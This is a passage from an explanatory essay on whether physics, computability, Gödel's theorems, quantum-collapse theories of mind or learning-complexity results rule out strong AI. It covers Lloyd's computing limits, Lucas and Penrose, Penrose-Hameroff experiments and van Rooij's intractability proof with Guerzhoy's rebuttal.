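Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, combined these limits to work out what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do at best. He called it the "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², its energy is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying by 4/h gives

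5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Dividing the work among more components does not raise the total, because each one then has less energy and runs more slowly. However, the figure depends on the assumption that every operation takes the machine to a distinguishable state, which Jordan questioned.

Lloyd estimated the memory of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer by counting the different states its energy could take. The count is highest when all the matter has turned into radiation, at about 590 million degrees, which gives a memory of 2 × 10³¹ bits. Each bit could flip about ten billion times before a signal crossed the computer, so the computer's parts would have to work almost independently.

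Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this machine, whose memory he compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting those errors would require it to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

He also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would release about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To avoid this, the computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible, and nobody knows how to build one that is.

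### How close is the brain to its limit?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at Landauer's minimum. Estimates of the number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and each passes on very roughly one signal a second. On these figures, each signal uses between 7 million and 70 million times the Landauer minimum. Simon Laughlin and colleagues made a more direct estimate in 1998 from measurements on blowfly eyes. They found that sending one bit across a synapse uses the energy from about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells. That is nearly 300,000 times the minimum.

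One reply is that a brain's energy use shouldn't be compared with the energy needed for erasure alone, because a brain also has to send signals over a distance and protect them from noise. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) cites Levy and Calvert's finding that communication uses 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex. Excluding communication energy reduces the gap to a factor of between 200,000 and 2 million.

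Reliability can account for much of the rest. Heat flips a switch into the wrong state with a probability of about e^(−B/kT), where B is the height of the energy barrier between its two states. Limiting these errors to one in 10¹⁵ requires a barrier of about 35 kT, or 50 times Landauer's minimum. If the switch loses that energy each time it operates, the gap shrinks to a factor of between 4,000 and 40,000.

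Synapses, however, change the voltage of the receiving cell by a graded amount rather than just switching on and off. A flow of N ions fluctuates by about √N, so a change accurate to 1% needs some 10,000 ions. If each ion takes about kT of energy, and this replaces the energy needed for the barrier, the brain comes within a factor of roughly 10 to 100 of its limit.

This last step favours the brain, because real synapses often fail to pass on a signal and are unlikely to be accurate to 1%. The argument also applies only to a warm device that moves ions along fibres and dissipates the energy of each signal. Optical fibres, for example, carry signals much further with little loss. Even if no device could do more computing per joule than the brain, a machine could still do more in total by using more energy. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains.

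Present-day electronics is also far from Landauer's limit. Reilly and Lloyd say a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times the minimum at room temperature. They also say that AI is about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain, and they attribute this to the design of the machines rather than any physical limit. They get that figure by comparing the megawatts used to train a language model with the 20 watts of a working brain, which isn't a fair comparison because developers train a model once and millions of people can then use it.

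### Can thermodynamics limit intelligence itself?

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring learning by the number of bits that a learner acquires about the structure of its surroundings for each joule it uses. They prove that a learner which gives off heat Q can acquire at most

Q / (kT ln 2) bits

if it keeps reusing the same memory and its own entropy does not change overall. At room temperature this allows 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. The proof combines an earlier inequality for learning systems with the fact that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from.

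They also show that the condition about memory matters because a learner with a free supply of blank memory could copy any amount of information while giving off arbitrarily little heat, if it worked slowly enough. So the theorem is a form of Landauer's principle applied to learning, and its limit can be avoided in the same way.

Takahashi and Hayashi's practical example compares two small language models. The larger one took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more to train and compressed a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text by an extra 450 million bits, which gives a score of 0.1 bits per joule. But twice as much test text would have doubled the score for the same training energy. They accept that such numbers depend on the chosen benchmark, and offer them for comparing systems under the same rules.

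Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to make unlikely but valid futures more likely. What counts as valid depends on the field, and for text it could mean that the sentences make sense. If these futures have probability δ without the system and P with it, the score is

(P − δ) / δ.

Raising the probability from one in a million to one in two therefore scores 499,999. Chattopadhyay proves that a system which simulates its own possible actions cannot score more than (α − 1)Φ in that simulation. Here Φ is the share of the valid futures that its model identifies, and α is the largest factor by which it can multiply the probability of any of them. The proof assumes that futures the model misses become no more likely. P is then at most αΦδ + (1 − Φ)δ, and subtracting δ and then dividing by δ gives the bound. The bound contains no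 temperature, energy or constant of nature. The highest possible score is 1/δ − 1, which depends only on how rare the chosen set of futures is.

### What the limits exclude and what they leave open

Physical laws rule out a literal Singularity, in which intelligence becomes infinite, if infinite intelligence requires infinite speed or memory. A machine of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, and in a finite time it can use only matter close enough for light to reach in that time. On Lloyd's figures, a kilogram of hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could double its speed fewer than 120 times.

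Known physical laws allow machines to do far more computation than the brain, even if they erase a bit with every operation. At Landauer's limit and room temperature, one megawatt could power 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations per second. If imitating one synaptic event took a million operations, that would be enough to imitate at least 350,000 brains. Engineers may never get close to this efficiency.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list the speed of light, Landauer's principle and the Bekenstein bound among the limits on any superintelligence. They add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular task, such as simulating a full human brain.

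Operations per second are a poor measure of intelligence. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that the chemistry in one human body performs 10²⁰ to 10²² operations per second, about as many as all the world's electronic computers. Most of these operations are ordinary metabolism, which continues during sleep.

What a computer can solve also depends on its method, in chess as in the travelling salesman problem. Lloyd's laptop, running for the present age of the universe, would perform about 2 × 10⁶⁸ operations, far too few to check the 10¹²⁰ or so possible games that Claude Shannon estimated in 1950. Yet an ordinary phone can beat the world champion. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that, in AI generally, just giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic problem. They report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition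 program from 2012, by about a factor of three each year since.

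## Is what a brain does computable?

Physics allows machines to do far more computation than a brain does, but the extra computation won't help if no computation can reproduce thinking. If critics could show this, they would have a case against strong AI on any computer, however fast.

The argument on the other side is short:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
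3. So a universal computer can simulate a brain, including the signals that a brain sends to the mouth and hands.
4. A computer that produces those signals behaves as a person does, and strong AI requires nothing more.

Few people in this dispute reject the first step. The second step, the physical Church-Turing thesis, is a conjecture. The last step follows from defining strong AI by behaviour.

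### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch gave the thesis its best-known form in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system", which includes anything that people can experiment on. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the outputs could tell it from the real system, even statistically. "Finite means" excludes machines that do infinitely many things in one step.

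In classical physics, an ordinary digital computer doesn't meet this standard. A numbered list can include every possible computer program but not every possible position of a ball, because the positions form a continuum. Deutsch therefore designed, on paper, a universal quantum computer. He argued that it could perfectly simulate any system that has a finite number of distinguishable states and interacts at least slightly with its surroundings, as every real system does. As evidence that real objects have finitely many states, he cited Bekenstein's work on black holes, the source of the disputed bound on information.

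Ordinary computers can compute every function that quantum computers can. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains, but the time it needs grows exponentially. Writing down the state of just 300 quantum bits can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will simulate a brain particle by particle in this way. Deutsch's principle is about what is physically possible. In practice, an engineer would have to find a coarser description of the brain that still captured its behaviour.

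An approximate simulation of a brain will drift away from the original, as a weather forecast drifts away from the weather. But heat and unreliable synapses already make a brain's activity unpredictable without making the person less intelligent. If the simulation's errors have no more effect than this noise, the simulated brain will do something that the real one might have done. Randomness doesn't make a brain impossible to simulate either. A programmer can attach a Geiger counter to a computer to supply random numbers, and in 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a machine with a fair coin can't compute any function that it couldn't compute without one.

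In his original paper, Deutsch wrote that whether nature obeys the principle "must remain open" until physicists better understand the state space and dynamics of the universe. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can refute because it doesn't specify how to measure energy. Such a principle can be refuted only if a theory that contradicts it passes its own tests.

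Deutsch later sounded more certain. In the 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he responded to Searle's complaint that people always compare the mind to the latest technology, once steam engines and telegraphs and now computers. He argued that the computer is not a metaphor, because universality follows from the known laws of physics. In a passage from the full essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says that universality was a guess until he "proved it" in the 1980s. But his 1985 proof covers systems with finitely many states that obey quantum theory. It is still a conjecture that everything in nature is such a system, an objection that *Why machines will still not rule the world* also raises.

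Some evidence supports the conjecture. *Quantum gravity computers* cites the many successful simulations of real processes, such as the flow of air around a car in a wind tunnel. Nerve cells are an example closer to the brain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electric currents through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. They used these equations to calculate that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

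The argument for strong AI also requires a weaker claim than Deutsch's full principle. A computer must be able to simulate whatever physics matters in the brain, but it doesn't have to be able to simulate the inside of a black hole. Physicists have tested the laws that govern atoms at body temperature very thoroughly, and those laws are computable as far as anyone knows, so a critic would have to find an exception in the brain.

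### Why the original Church-Turing thesis doesn't settle it

When Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published their work in 1936, a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote (Copeland and Shagrir 2019, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). Their original thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that an idealised clerk of this kind could compute. This is narrower than the claim that computers can do whatever brains do, which people sometimes say Church and Turing proved.

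That thesis has strong support. Several mathematicians proposed different definitions of rote calculation, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Turing also analysed what a clerk does, assuming for example that a clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. But his analysis doesn't cover the many things a clerk's brain does besides following the rules on the page, such as getting bored or noticing a better method.

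Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, concludes that the original Church–Turing thesis does not support the theory that inner computations explain our mental abilities. He treats that theory as an empirical hypothesis about brains. The theory could be false without weakening the argument for strong AI, because computers can simulate things that aren't computers, such as thunderstorms.

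### Might physics be uncomputable?

Turing proved that no step-by-step procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will stop or run forever. This "halting problem" is the standard example of something uncomputable. If a physical process could solve it, the physical Church-Turing thesis would be false.

Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three forms of the physical thesis. The modest form is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical computing system computes. The bold form is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system as accurately as one likes. The super-bold form is that a Turing machine can also answer every question about how a physical system will behave. They think it is unknown whether any of the three is true. The argument for strong AI uses the bold form.

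In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, from a description of how the particles in a material interact, whether the material has a "spectral gap", meaning a minimum energy needed to excite it from its lowest-energy state. They encoded the halting problem in an infinite grid of artificial particles. The proof is a problem for the super-bold thesis but not for the bold one, because a computer could still simulate any finite piece of the grid, just as it can run any program for a billion steps without knowing whether the program will ever stop. A brain has finitely many particles and lives for a finite time, so strong AI doesn't require an answer about what happens in an infinite grid.

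Other examples would refute the bold thesis if they were physically real. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation can turn a computable starting state into one that isn't computable. Nobody knows whether such a starting state can exist in nature. István Németi and his colleagues proposed a computer that uses general relativity. An observer flies into a rotating black hole while a machine on Earth runs a program and signals the observer if the program stops. Earth's whole infinite future passes in a finite time by the observer's clock, so if no signal arrives in that time, the observer knows that the program never stops. This requires a machine that lasts forever and never runs out of memory, and a black hole that behaves exactly as the equations describe.

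Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that the actual universe's physics is uncomputable, but they think it is too early to assert that it is computable. That seems right for physics in general. The case for computability is stronger for brains, because none of these examples resembles anything a neuron could do.

### What brains prove by existing

A weaker argument for strong AI does not need Deutsch's principle. People are made of matter and have general intelligence, so physics permits matter to be generally intelligent. This "existence proof" is about as secure as anything in the debate. It refutes any argument that no physical system can be generally intelligent, so a critic has to name something that brains have and machines could not.

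The existence proof doesn't show that a digital computer can be generally intelligent. The Sun shows that hydrogen fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years, but no power station can fuse hydrogen the same way, because the Sun relies on the gravity of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of gas. Intelligence might likewise depend on something that living tissue does and silicon chips don't.

Even then, engineers could try to build a machine that contains the necessary ingredient. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected about 800,000 living neurons in a dish to a simplified version of the video game Pong, and the cells' rallies became longer with practice. That is far from general intelligence, but a device made of neurons would still count as a machine. To rule out strong AI, a critic would have to show that it requires an ingredient no artefact could contain.

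### Gödel's theorem

Mathematical insight is the most famous candidate for something that people have and computers lack. The argument that computers lack it uses the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

The theorem is about formal systems, which have axioms and rules of inference, and in which a mechanical procedure can check whether any supposed proof follows them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states that if a formal system F is consistent and strong enough for some elementary arithmetic, then F can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its own language. This version includes a 1936 improvement by J. Barkley Rosser.

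Seven simple axioms about zero, counting, addition and multiplication are enough to meet the "some elementary arithmetic" condition in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Addition alone is not enough, since Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of adding whole numbers is complete.

Gödel used a description of F to construct a statement about whole numbers, usually called G, which is true exactly when F has no proof of G. Suppose F did prove G. Then F could also prove, by arithmetic, that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would therefore be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and therefore G is true.

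Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Neither theorem shows that some truths can't be proved in any system. Adding G to the axioms makes it provable, although the enlarged system will have its own unprovable statement.

### Lucas's argument and the step that fails

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's theorem shows that minds aren't machines. Suppose somebody claims that a machine is a complete model of a person's mind. The machine works by fixed rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F. If the machine is consistent, it can't produce F's Gödel statement G. But a person can see that G is true, so the model is incomplete.

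Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because Lucas can respond with the new machine's Gödel statement. He thought of the argument as a method for refuting any particular machine an opponent proposes.

The mistake is in the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove that too, since the proof uses only arithmetic that F already contains. To go further than the machine, the person must know that F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Hilary Putnam in 1960 and reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

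Checking a system's consistency is hard even for the people who know it best. In 1932 Church wrote to Gödel suggesting that the incompleteness theorem wouldn't apply to Church's own new system of logic. It didn't, but only because the system was inconsistent and could therefore prove everything, as his students Stephen Kleene and Rosser later showed. Church was one of the century's great logicians, yet he failed to see the inconsistency in a few pages of axioms he had written himself, and a formal system that described his whole mind would be enormously longer.

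The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out several replies from Lucas. He granted that people contradict themselves, but said they do so by mistake and correct themselves when they notice. An inconsistent machine could prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything. He also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all.

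The first reply doesn't account for contradictions that nobody has noticed. Church's system didn't lead him to believe that 0 = 1, because he had not yet found the steps that prove it. As for the second, a person may have to assume something that isn't true.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a shorter answer in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. If such a limitation shows that a machine is inferior to a mind, it also shows that Lucas is inferior to everyone else.

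Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that constructing the Gödel statement for a system requires a complete description of the system, so perhaps each of us is a Turing machine but can't find out which one. Later logicians studied this suggestion mathematically by considering an idealised reasoner who knows only truths, knows everything that follows from them, and can reflect on its own knowledge. William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that such a reasoner can't know of any particular machine that it is *that* machine. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that the reasoner can know without contradiction that it is *some* machine. The philosopher Peter Koellner used these results in 2018 to argue that Lucas's conclusion doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem, even with generous assumptions about human reasoning.

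Gödel claimed less than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first, because he thought reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. But he accepted that his theorems didn't rule out the second.

### Penrose's versions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In response to the possibility Benacerraf had raised, he argued that if mathematicians follow an algorithm too complicated for them to understand, their confidence in its results is a mystery. He said mathematicians don't accept anything on the authority of obscure rules, but break a proof down into steps that anyone can see to be correct.

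This confuses the proof with the process that finds it. Each step of a written proof may be obvious even though the brain activity that produced it is far too complicated to survey. A reader can check the proof without knowing anything about that activity.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose restated the argument in terms of the halting problem. The computations that act on a single whole number n can be listed as C₁(n), C₂(n) and so on. A procedure A is meant to identify computations that never stop, and it signals that C_q(n) never stops when A(q, n) itself stops. Penrose assumes that A is sound, meaning that this signal is always correct.

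Now consider A(n, n), which is a computation on the single number n. It must be somewhere in the list, say at position k, so A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n). Setting n equal to k gives

A(k, k) = C_k(k).

A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation. If it stopped, A would wrongly indicate that C_k(k) never stops, which is impossible because A is sound. Therefore C_k(k) never stops. A can't establish this, but anyone who knows that A is sound can do so by this argument.

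Penrose's argument is correct up to its conclusion that mathematicians don't discover truths by using a procedure they know to be sound. But he then concluded that they don't use any procedure at all, which doesn't follow. They might use one that is sound without their knowing it, or one that is slightly unsound. He thought both implausible, partly because advanced mathematics was of no use to our ancestors, so natural selection wouldn't have favored a procedure for it. But chess was of no use to them either, and general abilities that evolved because they helped in other ways could have made people capable of both.

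Penrose replied that individual mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them. His argument relies instead on the results that the mathematical community would accept beyond doubt after careful reflection. But to apply the argument, somebody must still know that this ideal community's standards are sound, and the only evidence for this is that mathematicians have not yet found a contradiction.

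*Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995), a review by the logician Solomon Feferman, found a number of technical errors in Penrose's book. In his published reply, Penrose acknowledged slips but held that they left the main argument intact. Feferman also objected to the picture of mathematics as a choice between following an algorithm and having an insight. Mathematicians reach their results by trial and error, analogy and inspiration, even though they could write most of the finished proofs in a single formal system. This description also fits a computer program, which can make guesses and check them too.

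In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) identified a second argument in the book that most reviewers had ignored and that he found much more interesting. It is meant to avoid having to check whether F is sound. It starts by assuming that F exactly captures a mathematician's reasoning, and that she assumes this too.

- She is confident that her own reasoning is sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
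- The system F′, which consists of F plus the statement "I am F", must then be sound as well.
- So the Gödel statement of F′ is true, and she has just worked this out from the supposition.
- But F′ contains everything that she can work out from the supposition, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel statement.

This is a contradiction, so she isn't F. Since F could be any system, it seems to follow that she isn't a machine.

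Chalmers located the fault in the reasoner's certainty that she is sound, which he argued can lead to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. The sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence" shows how. If she were certain of it, it would be false, and a sound reasoner is never certain of something false. So she will never be certain of it, which makes it true. But she has now proved it, so she is certain of it. Nothing in this reasoning assumes that she is a computer, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument can't be blamed on that assumption.

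Penrose answered that she needs to be certain of her soundness only for simple statements, such as "this computation never stops", for which the paradox doesn't arise. Koellner, who also examined this second argument, found that it relies on notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability themselves, which is where paradoxes like the one above come from. In the formal system he developed to handle such notions safely, the argument fails.

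Mathematicians also don't behave as if they had a general ability to solve the halting problem. They did not finish working out which Turing machines with only five internal states stop until 2024, when an online collaboration used computer programs to handle nearly all of the cases. It proved that the longest-running machine that does stop takes 47,176,870 steps. We would expect this kind of progress from reasoners who have good methods for many cases but no method that works for all of them.

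### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

If Penrose's argument from Gödel fails, there is no special reason to expect uncomputable physics in the brain. It could still be there, and Penrose has proposed where to look.

In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of being here and being there, but a measurement always finds it in one place. Standard theory doesn't explain how a single result comes about. Penrose suggests that gravity is responsible. On his proposal, a superposition of two arrangements of matter lasts for a time of about

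τ = ħ / E_G

where E_G measures how much the gravitational fields of the two arrangements differ. It is larger for heavier objects and, up to a point, for wider separations. After this time the superposition collapses to a single arrangement. Penrose suggests that the choice between them is neither random nor computable.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in the brain's microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for transporting material. Microtubules are made of a protein called tubulin. According to Penrose and Hameroff, large numbers of tubulin molecules enter a superposition together, and its collapse produces a moment of consciousness and influences when neurons fire. For 40 such moments a second, τ must be 25 milliseconds. This makes E_G about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, a trillionth of the typical energy of a molecule's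 random motion at body temperature. They estimated that a superposition with this E_G would require about 20 billion tubulins.

This depends on four conjectures all being true. Gravity has to cause collapse, the outcome has to be uncomputable, tubulins have to stay in superposition for milliseconds, and the collapses have to affect how people think. Experimenters can test some of these separately.

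Sandro Donadi and colleagues tested the first at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1.4 kilometres of rock, and published the result in 2020. In the physicist Lajos Diósi's version of gravitational collapse, collapse gives particles tiny random kicks, which make charged particles emit radiation. The team monitored a germanium crystal for about two months and counted 576 photons in the relevant energy range, where ordinary radioactivity should have produced about 506. The excess was far smaller than the simplest version of the theory predicts.

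Diósi's equations contain a length, R₀, that sets how finely the theory resolves each particle's mass. The smaller R₀ is, the more radiation the theory predicts. To fit the data, R₀ had to be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The natural choice, the distance over which a nucleus in the crystal spreads out, is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, ten times too small. In 2025 the XENONnT collaboration, which runs a dark-matter detector in the same laboratory, tightened the best existing limit by a factor of five.

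These results count against the most definite version of Penrose's proposal. In 2022 a group that included Diósi and members of the Gran Sasso team concluded that Penrose and Hameroff's theory is highly implausible if it uses Diósi's equations. The results don't refute Penrose's own proposal, because he has never specified equations for how a collapse unfolds and doesn't accept that it must give off radiation.

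In 2000, Max Tegmark estimated how long superpositions could last in the brain. A superposition loses its special quantum behaviour when the surroundings pick up information about which arrangement the object is in, a process called decoherence. In a warm, wet brain, every passing ion and water molecule can carry off this information. Tegmark estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The second figure is 250 billion times shorter than the required 25 milliseconds.

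Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. He had assumed that its two arrangements were about 24 nanometres apart, whereas in their theory the separation is comparable to the size of an atomic nucleus. They calculated that the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. The correction is fair, but on their own figures the superposition still ends at least 250 times too soon. They suggested that further protection, such as layers of ordered water around the microtubules, could make it last long enough. Nobody has shown that these layers protect superpositions in living neurons.

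Recent experiments have found unexpected behaviour in microtubules, but on very different scales from those the theory needs. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues reported that energy from ultraviolet light travels about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, further than they had expected, and that two anaesthetics reduced the distance. But that is shorter than one tubulin unit, and the energy lasts only a few nanoseconds. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that tubulin fluoresces more efficiently when assembled into microtubules, which they attributed to many molecules emitting light collectively.

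An experiment on rats, also from 2024, bears more directly on consciousness. Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug which binds to and stabilises microtubules. Under the anaesthetic isoflurane, the treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness. This suggests that isoflurane works partly by acting on microtubules, as Hameroff had predicted. But microtubules also carry supplies along nerve fibres and help to maintain synapses, so explaining the result doesn't require quantum superposition.

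Quantum computers compute the same functions as ordinary ones, so a microtubule that worked as a quantum computer would not make the brain uncomputable. Penrose's argument that the brain is uncomputable therefore requires physics beyond present quantum theory. In his Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch wrote that he and most researchers in quantum computation don't find either quantum computation or such new physics plausible as an explanation of what is special about human brains.

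In 1985, Deutsch described what evidence for uncomputable physics might look like. A theory could predict that a certain device solves the halting problem. An ordinary computer could refute the theory by finishing a program that the device had classified as never halting. If that never happened, and the theory also passed its other tests, physicists would have good reason to trust the device. Penrose and Hameroff cannot yet make such a prediction, because they have no rule that determines the outcome of a collapse.

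If they are right, the consequences will differ from one technology to another. A review of *Shadows of the Mind* in the London Review of Books explains that Penrose thinks a computer can't even imitate what a brain does. That would rule out both strong AI on a digital computer and uploading a mind to one. But Penrose accepts that people might build an intelligent device of another kind, if it used the same physical process as the brain.

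## Do results about learning and complexity rule out strong AI?

If the brain is computable, then some program behaves as a person does, but that doesn't mean anyone can find it. Engineers build today's leading AI systems by writing a learning procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs fit a large body of examples. Several researchers have argued that this method can't lead to human-level intelligence, and some offer theorems.

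We can check these arguments against people, who learn from limited experience, make mistakes and live in an unpredictable world, yet have human-level intelligence by definition. If an argument would also rule out human-level intelligence in people, then the argument or its definition of intelligence is flawed.

### Learning to imitate people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) draw the most sweeping conclusion, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a machine could in principle think like a person. But they claim to prove that building such a machine is intractable. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n³. For intractable problems the time grows faster, often exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. When n is 100, n³ is a million, but 2ⁿ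 is about 10³⁰.

They imagine an engineer who has perfect data and may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that takes a situation s and produces a behaviour A(s). Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they set a very low standard for success:

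probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s, and the vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set. If a person might show any of 10 behaviours out of 1,000, a random choice looks human 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by a margin ε. The margin may shrink as the situations take longer to describe, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n. The learning method needs only a similarly modest chance of finding such a program.

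The proof starts from a different problem, which Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hard in 2022. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of others, including many that people have tried for decades to solve quickly. When van Rooij and colleagues published their paper, nearly all computer scientists believed no such method exists, but nobody had proved it.

Hirahara's problem is to decide which of two things is true of a collection of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing at random. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

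If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, we could give it the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new strings. If some short program gets every label right, the method will sometimes find one that beats chance, but if no short program beats chance, it never will. Repeating the procedure enough times would tell us which case holds, which would make Hirahara's problem easy. Since that problem is hard, AI-by-Learning must be hard too.

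Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look impressive but won't match human behaviour even approximately. They argue that modelling one ability at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a fast way to combine the pieces would give engineers a fast method for the whole. They also advise anyone who finds an AI very human-like to test it more critically.

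### Does the proof concern human behaviour?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with data from human behaviour, but their proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source. Computer scientists already knew that some patterns are too hard to learn, and the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

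Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The argument would also show that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

The same is true of ordinary English. Suppose the situation is the beginning of a sentence and the behaviour is the next word. A word picked at random from a dictionary of 100,000 will almost never be the one the writer used, but a program that always guesses "the" will be right about one time in twenty. That program meets the theorem's standard for this kind of behaviour without learning anything, and language models do far better.

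Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a confusion about logic puzzles. The satisfiability problem asks whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. The problem is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two variables. Anyone who calls a particular puzzle intractable therefore has to show that it is one of the hard ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues could defend their conclusion by pointing to their claim that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so human behaviour might include patterns as hard as Hirahara's. Guerzhoy considers this defence too. If a person encrypts messages with a secret key, chosen at random and used once, no machine could learn to predict the output without seeing the key, but no other person could either. Repairing the proof would require finding behaviour that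 machines can't learn and that matters for intelligence. Guerzhoy also notes that van Rooij has stressed on social media that the proof covers only sources a computer can sample quickly. A great many of those sources still have nothing to do with people.

Children learn to behave like the people around them from far fewer examples than a language model needs. If no fast method could learn human behaviour from examples, children couldn't either. Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that evolution gives children's brains a head start. But such a head start is an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others, and engineers can build these into machines too. The network that learned ImageNet had one suited to pictures. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that the right biases for general intelligence can't be found, not that anyone knows them or ever will.

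Even a repaired theorem would be about imitating people, whereas strong AI has to match what people can achieve. A chess program doesn't need to choose the moves a person would. Developers also train language models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, without needing a human example of each solution.

### No free lunch

The best-known theorems about inductive bias are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise them, all learning methods perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely.

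Suppose the sun may or may not rise on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Two forecasters watch the first two mornings and predict the third. One always predicts the same as the second morning, and the other always predicts the opposite. Each is right in four of the eight histories. Any other rule is also right in four, because whatever happens on the first two mornings, the sun rises on the third in one possible history and doesn't in the other.

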